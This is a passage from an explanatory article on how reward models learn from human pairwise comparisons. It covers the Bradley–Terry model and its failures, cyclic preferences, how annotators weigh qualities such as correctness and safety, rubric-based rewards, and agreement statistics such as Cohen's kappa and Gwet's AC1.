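The formula can also fail without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, but split evenly between A and C. Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C by four to one. If developers compare each pair equally often, the best fit predicts 56 per cent for A over B, 56 per cent for B over C and 61 per cent for A over C. All three predictions are wrong. (Annotators with different tastes can produce results like these, and a single score then has to average over them.)

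### What the scores mean when the formula is wrong

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for the formula to hold. For each prompt, there must be a positive number h for every response such that the odds of A being chosen over B equal h(A)/h(B) in every compared pair. These numbers are the strengths from the marble bag, and their logarithms are the scores.

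One way of producing comparison data guarantees that each response can be given a strength, so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. For each prompt, the developer draws the winner from one distribution of responses and, independently, the loser from another. A response's strength is its share of winners divided by its share of losers, and its score is the logarithm of that strength. Suppose A makes up 30 per cent of winners and 10 per cent of losers, while B makes up 20 per cent of each. A's strength is then 0.3/0.1 = 3, and B's is 0.2/0.2 = 1. A beats B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of all comparisons, and B beats A in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent, so the odds are three to one, the same as the ratio of their strengths.

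With synthetic data, a developer can draw winning and losing responses independently by using one model to write good responses and another to write bad ones. Human comparisons are different because the annotator sees both responses before choosing the winner. Bradley–Terry may still hold for her choices, since independent draws are sufficient but not necessary. The result therefore offers little reassurance about human data, where whether Bradley–Terry holds depends on how people choose. One warning sign, according to Pukdee and colleagues, is a dataset where someone produced each winner by editing the loser.

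If the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry predictions closest to the true preferences. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer collects, even when people's preferences stay the same. In the example with an even split between A and C, the prediction for A over B falls from 56 to 51 per cent if the developer compares A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs. It rises to 64 per cent if the developer compares them a tenth as often.

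In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered preferences so that no set of scores could fit them, but left the closest set unchanged. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, so training approached the closest set. But the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences followed the formula.

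### How much data the scores need

Even when the formula holds, some scores take far more comparisons to learn than others. One reason is that the true gap between two scores can be small. A reward model orders two responses correctly as long as its error about their gap is smaller than the gap, so a small gap requires a more precise estimate. As a rough guide, 20 comparisons can distinguish a 73 per cent preference from an even split, but a 51 per cent preference takes 10,000.

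The other factor is how well the comparisons connect the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never across the two pairs, a developer could add 10 to the scores of both A and B without changing any prediction about the data. More comparisons of A with B would not show whether A beats C, but one comparison of B with C would at least link the two pairs.

A reward model can connect responses that nobody compared, because it scores them by features they share. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity in terms of scoring functions. Connectivity is high if any two functions that score the test responses differently also disagree clearly about the training pairs, so that the training data can be used to tell which function is better. In their simulations, always pairing winners with very weak or very strong losers led to low connectivity and poor accuracy. When the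 margins between winners and losers were very small, however, improving connectivity hardly improved accuracy.

Reward models were also trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Two of the training sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, focus on safety. They had low connectivity to the test data (3.3 and 0.9, in ten-thousandths) and led to accuracies of 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. SHP, which draws on Reddit discussions, had a connectivity of 15.1 and reached 78.4 per cent, although its margins were the smallest of the four. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy, 82.2 per cent, and the largest margins, with a connectivity of 9.0.

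Four datasets are too few to settle the question, and the accuracy figures measure agreement with another reward model's labels, not with people. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. It is still plausible that a developer who wants a reward model for everyday requests should collect comparisons on everyday requests, even if choices in another domain are more clear-cut.

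A response with few comparisons may score too high by chance, which is a particular problem when a developer looks for the highest-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses where the one with the highest fitted score is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best choice, however many comparisons the developer collects. They recommend lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. The penalty for moving away from the original model serves a similar purpose.

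### A model that allows cycles

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model replaces each response's single score with a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, response A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and response B has b₁ and b₂. The model calculates

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and converts s into a probability with σ, as before. Swapping the responses changes the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, s becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

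When both numbers can vary, the model can represent the two-to-one cycle exactly. The three vectors can be arrows from the centre of a circle, each 0.89 long and 120 degrees from the next. Then s is 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, and σ turns each of these into 67 per cent. With more numbers in each vector, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a set of responses. It also needs to process each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

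Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing. This confirms the mathematics, but the researchers constructed the cycles for the test. They also report that their model consistently outperformed Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, a more relevant test because it wasn't built around cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the approach by modelling the ranked and cyclic parts of preferences separately.

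Allowing cycles makes it harder to say what the language model should learn. In the two-to-one cycle, no response is best, because each one loses to another. Some researchers therefore train the language model to win as many comparisons as possible in a game against the strongest rival model. The best strategy in this cycle is to produce each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

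### Whether people's choices are cyclic

Bradley–Terry predicts occasional cycles, so finding some is not evidence against it. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and each choice is independent, about 13 per cent of triples will form a cycle by chance. With three equally good responses, the figure is 25 per cent. The experts in the painting study produced cycles in fewer than 5 per cent of triples, which gives no sign that individual judges systematically produce cycles.

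Evidence about cycles in preferences between language-model responses (A over B, B over C, but C over A) comes mostly from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but reports cycle rates only for AI judges: 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that AI judges' cycles were concentrated in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. This looks more like random choice between near-equals than a stable circular preference, though people may behave differently.

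Cycles in a group's preferences are harder to rule out because they can occur even when every member is consistent, as in the Condorcet example. If three annotators each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the majority's preferences would form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. People who share some standards should produce fewer cycles. To test this, researchers would need many people to compare the same three responses in all three pairs. Training datasets usually hold one annotator's choice per pair, which isn't enough to distinguish a cycle in the group's preferences from chance.

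## The qualities annotators compare and how they are weighed

Annotators may notice a wrong date, a broken word limit and a cold tone in the same response, but a reward model trained on their comparisons gives each response a single score. Developers therefore usually tell annotators which qualities should count. Most guidelines cover correctness, instruction-following, clarity, helpfulness, safety and tone, though under varying names. Each quality takes different knowledge to judge, and some are much more subjective than others.

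### Correctness and instruction-following

A response is correct if its statements are true and its reasoning is sound. To judge this, an annotator has to know the subject or look things up. She can check code by running it and arithmetic by redoing it. When a question has a settled answer, correctness is less a matter of opinion than the other qualities, but checking it can take a long time. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected comparisons in seven languages and told annotators to reject any that required specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking.

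When both responses contain factual errors, annotators again have to rely on opinion to choose between them. Suppose a user asks about dried kidney beans. One response gives a safe recipe but says the beans originally came from Africa, when they came from the Americas. The other gets the history right but recommends putting the beans in a slow cooker without boiling them first, which can leave enough of a natural toxin to make people ill. An annotator can look up both errors. The second is obviously worse for someone about to cook, though the first might matter more to a pupil writing about the history of crops.

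A response follows instructions if it does what the user asked, in the way the user asked. The annotator has to find every requirement, including any from earlier in the conversation, and check each one. A program can check some requirements, such as word count or format, but others, such as whether a text sounds like a diary, need a reader's judgment.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, turned these checks into a procedure. They used language models to break each of 842 instructions into a checklist of separate constraints, 5.4 on average, and had people correct the lists. Scripts checked some of the constraints. For the rest, two annotators independently marked each constraint as followed or not followed, and any omission or error counted as not followed. The quality of response y is then the share of constraints it follows:

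r(y) = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of constraints, and each j is 1 if the response follows that constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

Wen and colleagues recorded a preference between two responses only if one did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. They recorded no preference if one response followed the first two constraints and the other followed only the third, even though the first response followed a larger share of the constraints. With this rule, they didn't have to decide how much each constraint matters.

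Two annotators then reviewed every preference, and the researchers kept the 71.2 per cent that both accepted. They removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the loser broke it less badly, and pairs in which the loser was better written. These exclusions suit a benchmark that needs firm answers, but they remove many of the hard cases. If the limit is 80 words, a response of 82 words and one of 140 both score 0 for length, although most readers would treat them very differently.

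The two answers about the blue sky show how narrow the resulting verdict is. Answer B follows all three constraints, because it explains the colour, addresses a ten-year-old and stays under 80 words. Answer A breaks the word limit. B therefore wins on instruction-following despite its physics error, since the user never wrote "be accurate". (The reviewers would probably have removed this pair, because A is better in another respect.)

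Some pairs are hard because the instructions conflict. In one example from the benchmark, the developer's standing instructions require exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. One response obeys the developer and the other obeys the user. A program can check the number of sentences and the quotation marks, but somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority. Wen and colleagues gave priority to the developer's. On examples with conflicts like this, most AI judges that compared whole responses did worse than random guessing.

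### Clarity and helpfulness

A response is clear if its intended reader can follow it without undue effort. Annotators often have to judge clarity for readers who know much less than they do, which is difficult because they can't forget what they know. Readability formulas measure features such as word and sentence length, and researchers can test what readers have understood, but annotators rarely have such test results. Some guidelines use a related quality instead. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators judged "naturalness", meaning which response sounded more human in its flow and tone, but a text can flow very well and still confuse a beginner.

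Annotators comparing two responses for clarity could choose differently depending on whether they consider the effort of reading or what the reader knows afterwards. Suppose a first-time buyer asks how mortgage interest works. One response says only that interest is like rent on borrowed money. The other adds, in three dense sentences, that the bank charges interest on the remaining debt, so the interest part of each payment shrinks over the years. The first response is easier to read, but a patient reader would understand her bank statement better after reading the second.

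Helpfulness is how far a response advances the user's purpose. Annotators have to infer that purpose from the prompt, and they interpret "helpful" in different ways. They can check helpfulness objectively only when there is an outcome to observe, such as whether a printer works again.

A student might paste in a broken spreadsheet formula and ask what is wrong with it. One response gives the corrected formula, while the other explains how brackets work and lets her find the mistake. The first is more helpful if she has a deadline in ten minutes, and the second if she has an exam next week, but an annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess which situation she is in.

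Helpfulness overlaps with the other qualities, since a wrong or confusing answer is usually less helpful. Some guidelines therefore treat helpfulness as almost the same as overall quality. Mikhailov and colleagues, for instance, told annotators to judge overall quality by which response was most helpful and satisfactory for the user.

### Safety and tone

A response is safe if it is unlikely to hurt anyone or help someone else do so. To judge this, an annotator needs to know something about the hazard and consider who might plausibly send the prompt. She can look up facts about the hazard, and a developer can list forbidden content, but how much risk is acceptable is still a question of values.

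Refusals make safety hard to compare. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One response refuses because the question concerns toxic gas, while the other warns the user never to combine bleach with ammonia or acids and explains why. The refusal is safer if annotators consider only how someone could misuse the answer, but the warning is safer if they also consider the accidents it might prevent. Mikhailov and colleagues avoided such cases by telling annotators to reject any pair in which either model refused. That may be one reason annotators judged safety a tie in 94.6 per cent of comparisons, and it means the dataset provides little evidence about when a refusal should win.

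Tone is the manner in which a response addresses the user, such as warm, formal or blunt. Software can detect swearing, but whether a sentence is patronising depends on the reader, so the annotator has to imagine how the user would take it. Tone is hard to check even when the user has asked for a particular style. Wen and colleagues found that AI judges did better on constraints about numbers and format than on constraints about style or a given situation, such as writing as a confused elderly person. The gap between AI judges and people was also widest for style and situation. The researchers suggest that a simple yes or no may not suit these constraints.

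Warmth can also conflict with candour. A user shares her first short story and asks whether to send it to a magazine this week. One response praises the dialogue and wishes her luck. The other tells her the ending doesn't work and that she should write another draft. An annotator who judges tone alone might well choose the first, even if she thinks the second is more useful. The annotator would have to read the story to judge whether the criticism is fair.

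### How the weighting decides the winner

Annotators who agree about every quality can still choose different answers. Suppose two people both give answer A about the sky 10 out of 10 for correctness and 4 for instruction-following, and give answer B 7 and 10. They consider the answers equal in every other way. Each person then combines the marks:

total = w · correctness + (1 − w) · instruction-following

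Here w is the weight a person gives to correctness. A parent who cares mainly about the physics might use 0.8, while a teacher with little space on a worksheet might use 0.5.

| | Correctness | Instruction-following | Parent's total (w = 0.8) | Teacher's total (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Answer B | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The parent chooses A and the teacher chooses B, although they agree on every mark. With these marks, the winner changes when w passes two thirds. The marks also involve opinion. If both people had given B only 4 for correctness, because they thought the error was more serious, the winner would change at one half, and the teacher would rate the answers equally.

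Few annotators weigh qualities by explicit arithmetic, and many would find it hard to state their weights. Developers can let annotators decide the weighting, specify an order of priority, ask for a separate judgment on each quality or write a rubric.

### Leaving "better" undefined

The simplest approach is to ask which response is better and let annotators decide what "better" means. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge the quality of responses, and deliberately kept the instructions generic to allow personal interpretations. Half of the 720 pairs came from data about helpfulness and half from data about harmlessness. One annotator could therefore rate a firm refusal highly while another rated it poorly for being useless.

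The same annotators also rated each response separately on another occasion. In 60 per cent of cases, an annotator's choice matched the one implied by her own ratings, counting "no preference" as a possible choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. Annotators had no definition of quality, so they could easily have applied different criteria each time. The study can't show how much a definition would have helped, because no group worked from one.

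When developers don't define what makes one response better than another, annotators can consider qualities that nobody thought to list. For example, they can reject a response that is accurate, clear and polite but misses the point. But developers then learn only which response annotators preferred, not why.

### Setting an order of priority

With a strict order of priority, annotators compare responses on the most important quality and move to the next one only if there is a tie. A wins the sky comparison if correctness comes first, and B wins if instruction-following does. This method avoids having to choose weights, but it lets the slightest difference in the first quality outweigh any difference in the others. For example, if correctness comes first, an excellent answer with one wrong date would lose to an accurate response that is off topic.

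OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT set a more flexible order of priority. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. Contractors could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

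When contractors compared responses for the training data, however, they put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The reward model was therefore trained on a different priority from the one used in the final evaluation. The two priorities probably favour the same response on most everyday prompts, but when a request is dubious, a fully cooperative response could be preferred in training and rated worse than the alternatives in the evaluation.

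The contractors also labelled individual responses for specific problems. Dsouza and Kovatchev count 12 labels, including hallucination (invented content) and toxicity. Only the label for overall quality used a seven-point scale. But the reward model learned from the rankings, so these labels didn't determine how it weighed one problem against another.

In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for which they collected two separate sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the less preferred of the two. The crowdworkers used their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful".

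The researchers found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This makes sense because a polite refusal often wins when the user wants something dangerous and loses when the user wants a recipe. A reward model trained on both sets could learn to tell these situations apart. But each comparison recorded only one verdict, so the data didn't show how an annotator would weigh a response's helpfulness against its risks. Developers set part of that weighting when they choose the mix of data, because adding more comparisons about harm gives harmlessness more influence.

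### Collecting a verdict for each quality

Under a recent guideline by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators give several separate verdicts on each pair of responses. They first read the prompt and both responses, checking facts where necessary. They then say which response better completes the request, which sounds more human, which is more truthful, which is less harmful and which is best overall. They must judge each criterion independently. For each one, they choose A, B, a tie or "I am not sure" and explain the choice in two or three sentences. A comparison takes 12 minutes on average, and another person reviews the result.

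In one example, the user asks for the actor Chris Tucker's first film. Response A correctly names *House Party 3*. Response B names *Friday*, then says this wasn't his debut and names *Panther*. The annotator preferred A for truthfulness and overall quality, and called a tie on the other three criteria. The separate verdicts show that A won because of its truthfulness, which a single overall choice would not have shown.

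Annotators who judge each criterion separately must still weigh the criteria against each other to reach an overall verdict. In 225 of the 2,205 comparisons (10.2 per cent), annotators preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another, and had to decide which criterion mattered more. The data at least show which way they decided, so a developer could study those cases.

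### Whether separate verdicts are really separate

Conflicts may be rare because good responses tend to be good in several ways, or because an annotator's opinion of one quality affects her judgement of the others. Psychologists call this influence the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were more closely correlated than he thought plausible.

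The ratings in HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues extended with comparisons, show a similar pattern. Annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness and helpfulness correlated at more than 0.9, coherence and helpfulness at about 0.5, and verbosity and helpfulness hardly at all. A developer who pays for both correctness and helpfulness ratings therefore gets little more information than from one of them. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a wrong answer is rarely much help. But the same person gave all five ratings in one sitting, so we can't tell from the correlation how much comes from one rating influencing another. Coherence may have correlated less with helpfulness because most responses were coherent.

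To separate the two explanations, researchers could change one quality and leave the rest alone. For example, they could insert a false date into a well-written answer and ask new annotators to rate its clarity. If the clarity ratings fell, the drop would be spillover, since a wrong date is as easy to read as a right one.

Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons suggest that overall verdicts sometimes follow a single criterion. In French, annotators called a tie in 4.9 per cent of comparisons for both relevance (how well a response completes the request) and overall quality, but in at least 89 per cent for naturalness, truthfulness and safety. Unless they had reasons other than the listed criteria, relevance must have decided most of the overall verdicts. Across all seven languages, annotators called a tie on overall quality in only 13.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 42.7 per cent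 for relevance, 38.4 per cent for naturalness and 72.4 per cent for truthfulness.

Annotators seem to have applied different standards even with the same written definition. They called a tie on naturalness in 95.1 per cent of French comparisons and 12.8 per cent of Spanish ones, although the prompts were translations of the same 20 instructions and the responses came from the same five models. It seems more likely that the annotators disagreed about how large a difference had to be to rule out a tie than that the models differed more from each other in Spanish than in French. Only one annotator labelled each comparison, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

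Asking about each quality in a separate session might reduce spillover, but it would take people much longer. Mikhailov and colleagues tested a version of this with AI judges, which either gave all five verdicts together or considered each criterion on its own. Separating the criteria lowered the judges' average score for matching human verdicts by only 0.2 points out of 100, but by 3 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts. AI judges may well differ from people here, but the result is a reason not to assume that more separation is always better.

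### Turning separate verdicts into one signal

The language model has to learn from a single score, so developers must combine the judgments of different qualities, often by taking a simple average. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a reward model on data with 19 attributes, including helpfulness, coherence and instruction-following, and averaged its predictions across them to get one reward. They call the single number convenient for standard training, but argue that it loses information about how people could reasonably judge the response.

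When a developer averages attributes equally, the weight each quality gets depends on how the developer divides up the qualities. If a list has three attributes that all measure roughly how helpful a response is and one for safety, helpfulness gets three quarters of the weight, which the developer may not have intended.

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between the qualities. They argue that narrow criteria are simpler than an overall judgement, so annotators can apply them more consistently. But they found conflicting preferences in nearly 30 per cent of samples from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses on four qualities. They attribute these conflicts mainly to poor data rather than genuine trade-offs.

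The researchers address this by filtering the data before training. They train a small reward model for each quality, then use it to estimate which response is better on that quality in comparisons made on other qualities. Suppose an annotator preferred response B to response A for instruction-following, but the reward models for correctness, clarity and tone all score A higher. The method gives this comparison a low priority. It gives a high priority to comparisons where the other reward models also score the annotator's choice higher. Training on 30 per cent of the data, selected this way, gave better results than training on all of it.

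This supports their view that many conflicts are noise, but it may also be that responses that win on every quality are easier to learn from. The filter would also tend to discard comparisons like the one about the sky, where the answers have different strengths and neither verdict is a mistake. A language model trained on the rest would get little guidance on what to do when it can't satisfy every quality at once.

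### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a response, each checked separately. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did both in *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following*. Typically, an AI judge checks each criterion, and the language model's reward depends on how many criteria its response meets. People may help write the criteria, but they don't have to choose between responses.

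Rubrics are useful because they make the standard visible. If a response scores badly, the developer can see which criterion it failed. If the standard is wrong, she can change one line, whereas correcting a reward model trained on comparisons would require new data. Judging a response against one criterion is also a narrower task than deciding which of two responses is better.

Wen and colleagues' benchmark offers some evidence that AI judges rank responses more accurately when they check each constraint on a list than when they compare whole responses. The researchers measured how well judges ranked several responses to the same prompt, with 1 for a perfect match with the correct order and 0 for no relationship. GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 with the list and 0.456 without it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395 with it and 0.288 without. People using the same lists scored 0.755. But the researchers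 had derived the correct order from these lists, so the test favoured judges that used them.

A second test in the same study gives rubrics less support. Wen and colleagues had the judges pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new prompts, then measured what share of the constraints the chosen response followed. Of the 12 general language models tested with both methods, eight did slightly better by comparing whole responses than by using the lists. GPT-5-mini's choices followed 85.7 per cent of the constraints when it compared responses and 83.8 per cent when it used the lists.

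One likely reason is that counting yes-or-no answers often produces ties. If the judge finds that three responses meet every criterion, the rubric can't be used to pick the best one, so the researchers averaged the quality of the tied responses. But comparing whole responses took much more work, because eight responses form 28 pairs. The lists performed nearly as well with only eight assessments per prompt, which is useful when a language model writes thousands of responses during training.

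### Whether a rubric replaces preference

Critics can reply that someone has to decide what goes into the rubric, and that this is itself a preference judgement. A rubric for the sky prompt might check whether the answer

1. explains that sunlight scatters,
2. identifies air molecules as the cause,
3. stays under 80 words,
4. uses words a ten-year-old knows, and
5. sounds friendly.

Answer A fails only the word limit, and answer B fails only the point about air molecules, so both score four out of five. A wins five to four if the developer adds "contains no false statements", but B wins by the same score if she adds "fits on a worksheet" instead. Both additions sound reasonable, and the choice between them, made before anyone reads the answers, determines which answer wins.

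Developers can weight the criteria differently, but then they have to choose the weights. *Two-stage LLM-as-a-judge using required and bonus criteria* (Tsunefuji et al., 2026) divides criteria into those a response must meet and those that earn extra credit. This resembles an order of priority, and someone still has to decide whether a word limit, for example, is required or a bonus.

The benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers text, images, audio and video, and includes a written criterion with each comparison. The same two responses can have different winners under different criteria, so the reward model needs the criterion as input to score them. A developer could then apply the teacher's standard to the teacher's requests and the parent's standard to the parent's requests, instead of finding one weighting for both.

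Good criteria are hard to write. For Jin and colleagues' benchmark, three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria and then judged the responses. The researchers discarded 23 per cent of the instances because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15 per cent because the annotators' preferences conflicted even with written criteria. For some of their training data, the researchers instead gave GPT-4o pairs of existing responses and had it write a user preference that would favour one of them.

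A judge's opinion also affects how they apply the rubric. A criterion like "sounds friendly" leaves much more room for opinion than "under 80 words". Mikhailov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins, which found that AI judges favoured their own responses more strongly on subjective criteria, such as tone, than on criteria that were easier to verify.

A rubric can still be better than an undefined choice. Whoever writes it makes a judgement once and in writing, so colleagues and users can object to it. Annotators who compare whole responses make similar judgements thousands of times, usually without recording them. But they can penalise faults that the rubric's writer never anticipated.

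Developers can also combine the two approaches by using comparisons to set the weights of a rubric. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and jₖ is 1 when a response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(B beats A) = σ( Σ wₖ · (jₖ(B) − jₖ(A)) )

In the sky example, the answers differ only on the second and third criteria, so this becomes σ(w₃ − w₂). If 73 per cent of teachers choose B, the word limit must weigh 1 more for them than the point about air molecules. If only 27 per cent of parents choose B, it must weigh 1 less for them. If a developer pools equal numbers of choices from both groups, B wins half the time and the two weights are equal, which fits neither group.

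## How consistency between judgements is measured

Researchers use the term agreement for how often different annotators make the same choice on the same comparison. If 73 per cent of teachers and 27 per cent of parents prefer the short answer about the sky, two teachers picked at random will agree 61 per cent of the time, while a teacher and a parent will agree only 39 per cent of the time.

Consistency can also mean that an annotator makes the same choice when she sees the same comparison again (test–retest consistency), that her choices across different pairs never form a cycle (transitivity), or that her choices match a reference label, such as a verdict that experts settled on beforehand.

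An annotator can score well on several of these measures and still judge badly. Someone who always picks the longer response will make transitive choices and choose the same way when a pair is repeated, and two such annotators will always agree with each other. Only comparing their choices with reference labels could reveal this bias, and only if the experts who provided the labels don't share it.

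In real data too, judges can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare all six pairs among four AI-generated designs. They found no circular choices in the data they released, though the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some cycles. The designers' rankings of overall preference agreed only weakly, at about 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

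*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with a reference label in role-played conversations. Three experts labelled 152 comparisons as A, B, both good or both poor, and cross-checked the results. A single trained annotator matched the experts' label 83.6 per cent of the time, and the best of four AI judges did so 44.7 per cent of the time. These figures measure accuracy only to the extent that the experts were right.

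### Raw agreement and kappa

When more than two annotators judge the same comparison, researchers usually average agreement over every pair of annotators. If three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that comparison is 33 per cent.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts agreed on which of two long research reports was better. AI systems had written both reports on the same question after searching the web. The 16 experts, who all had at least a master's degree, were asked to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. Three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of comparisons.

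These numbers look better than they are, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time, and three will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. As *DeepSurvey* (2026) explains, pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each choose the left response half the time, they will both choose left by chance in 25 per cent of comparisons and both choose right in another 25, so pₑ is 0.5. With 70 per cent observed agreement,

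κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

The annotators' agreement is 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups of annotators in 1971, calculating chance agreement from each label's share of all their judgements combined.

Lv and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.428. When there are two options and each is chosen equally often, kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus one. The raw agreement here is 0.714, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428, so kappa is the raw agreement on a different scale.

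Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues plausibly attribute the differences to how far experts can verify claims in each field. If choices were evenly split in each field, two experts would agree about 75 per cent of the time on law and 67 per cent on the arts.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists the usual bands, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The bands don't adjust for how many options annotators had, how often they used each one, or whether researchers removed any judgements before calculating kappa, all of which can change kappa a great deal.

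### When annotators nearly always choose the same side

Imagine that two annotators compare a new model's responses with an old model's on 200 prompts. Both choose the new model on 165 prompts and the old one on 5. On the other 30 they disagree, with each choosing the old model 15 times. They agree 85 per cent of the time, and each picks the new model 90 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

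κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

The low value reflects real disagreement. Each annotator preferred the old model's response on 20 prompts, but only 5 of those prompts were the same. The annotators agree that the new model is usually better, but they mostly disagree about which prompts are the exceptions.

But kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the choices. Suppose she had shuffled the responses so that the new model's appeared on the left half the time, and recorded "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old". Each annotator would choose left about half the time, so chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same judgements would give a kappa of 0.70. The value of 0.17 measures agreement beyond the annotators' shared preference for the new model, whereas 0.70 counts that preference as agreement. The value of 0.70 is usually more relevant for training a reward model, because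 the reward model receives the text of the responses and not the name of the model that wrote them.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case. Its benchmark tests whether a model applies a stored user preference in the right situations. Two annotators checked whether each of 200 pairs of situations was properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 per cent of pairs. Kappa was 0 because an annotator who accepts everything will agree with one who accepts 99.5 per cent of items 99.5 per cent of the time, whatever the items contain.

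The other checks in the same study show how little raw agreement and kappa need to move together. The annotators agreed on 97.75 per cent of 400 judgements about whether a request was natural and answerable. But one annotator rejected three situations and the other six, with no overlap, so kappa was −0.010. When they judged which candidate replies were acceptable, they agreed less often, 87.7 per cent of the time, and kappa was 0.728. On whether a remembered preference still held, both said yes all 400 times. Kappa is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. (These were checks of benchmark items, not choices between answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

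Some researchers use a different correction, Gwet's AC1, in such cases. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted test questions into two categories and were unanimous on 84 per cent of them, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, while AC1 was 0.88. With two options, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one option, so chance agreement shrinks as choices become more lopsided. For the 200 prompts above, using AC1 lowers chance agreement from 0.82 to 0.18 and raises the corrected score from 0.17 to 0.82.

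AC1 has the opposite weakness. It would be about 0.99 for the PairPref annotators because they both accepted nearly everything, even though they disagreed on the only item that either of them rejected. No single coefficient can capture both their high overall agreement and their disagreement on that item. Readers can calculate any of the coefficients from the counts for each combination of choices.

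### Strength of preference and weighted kappa

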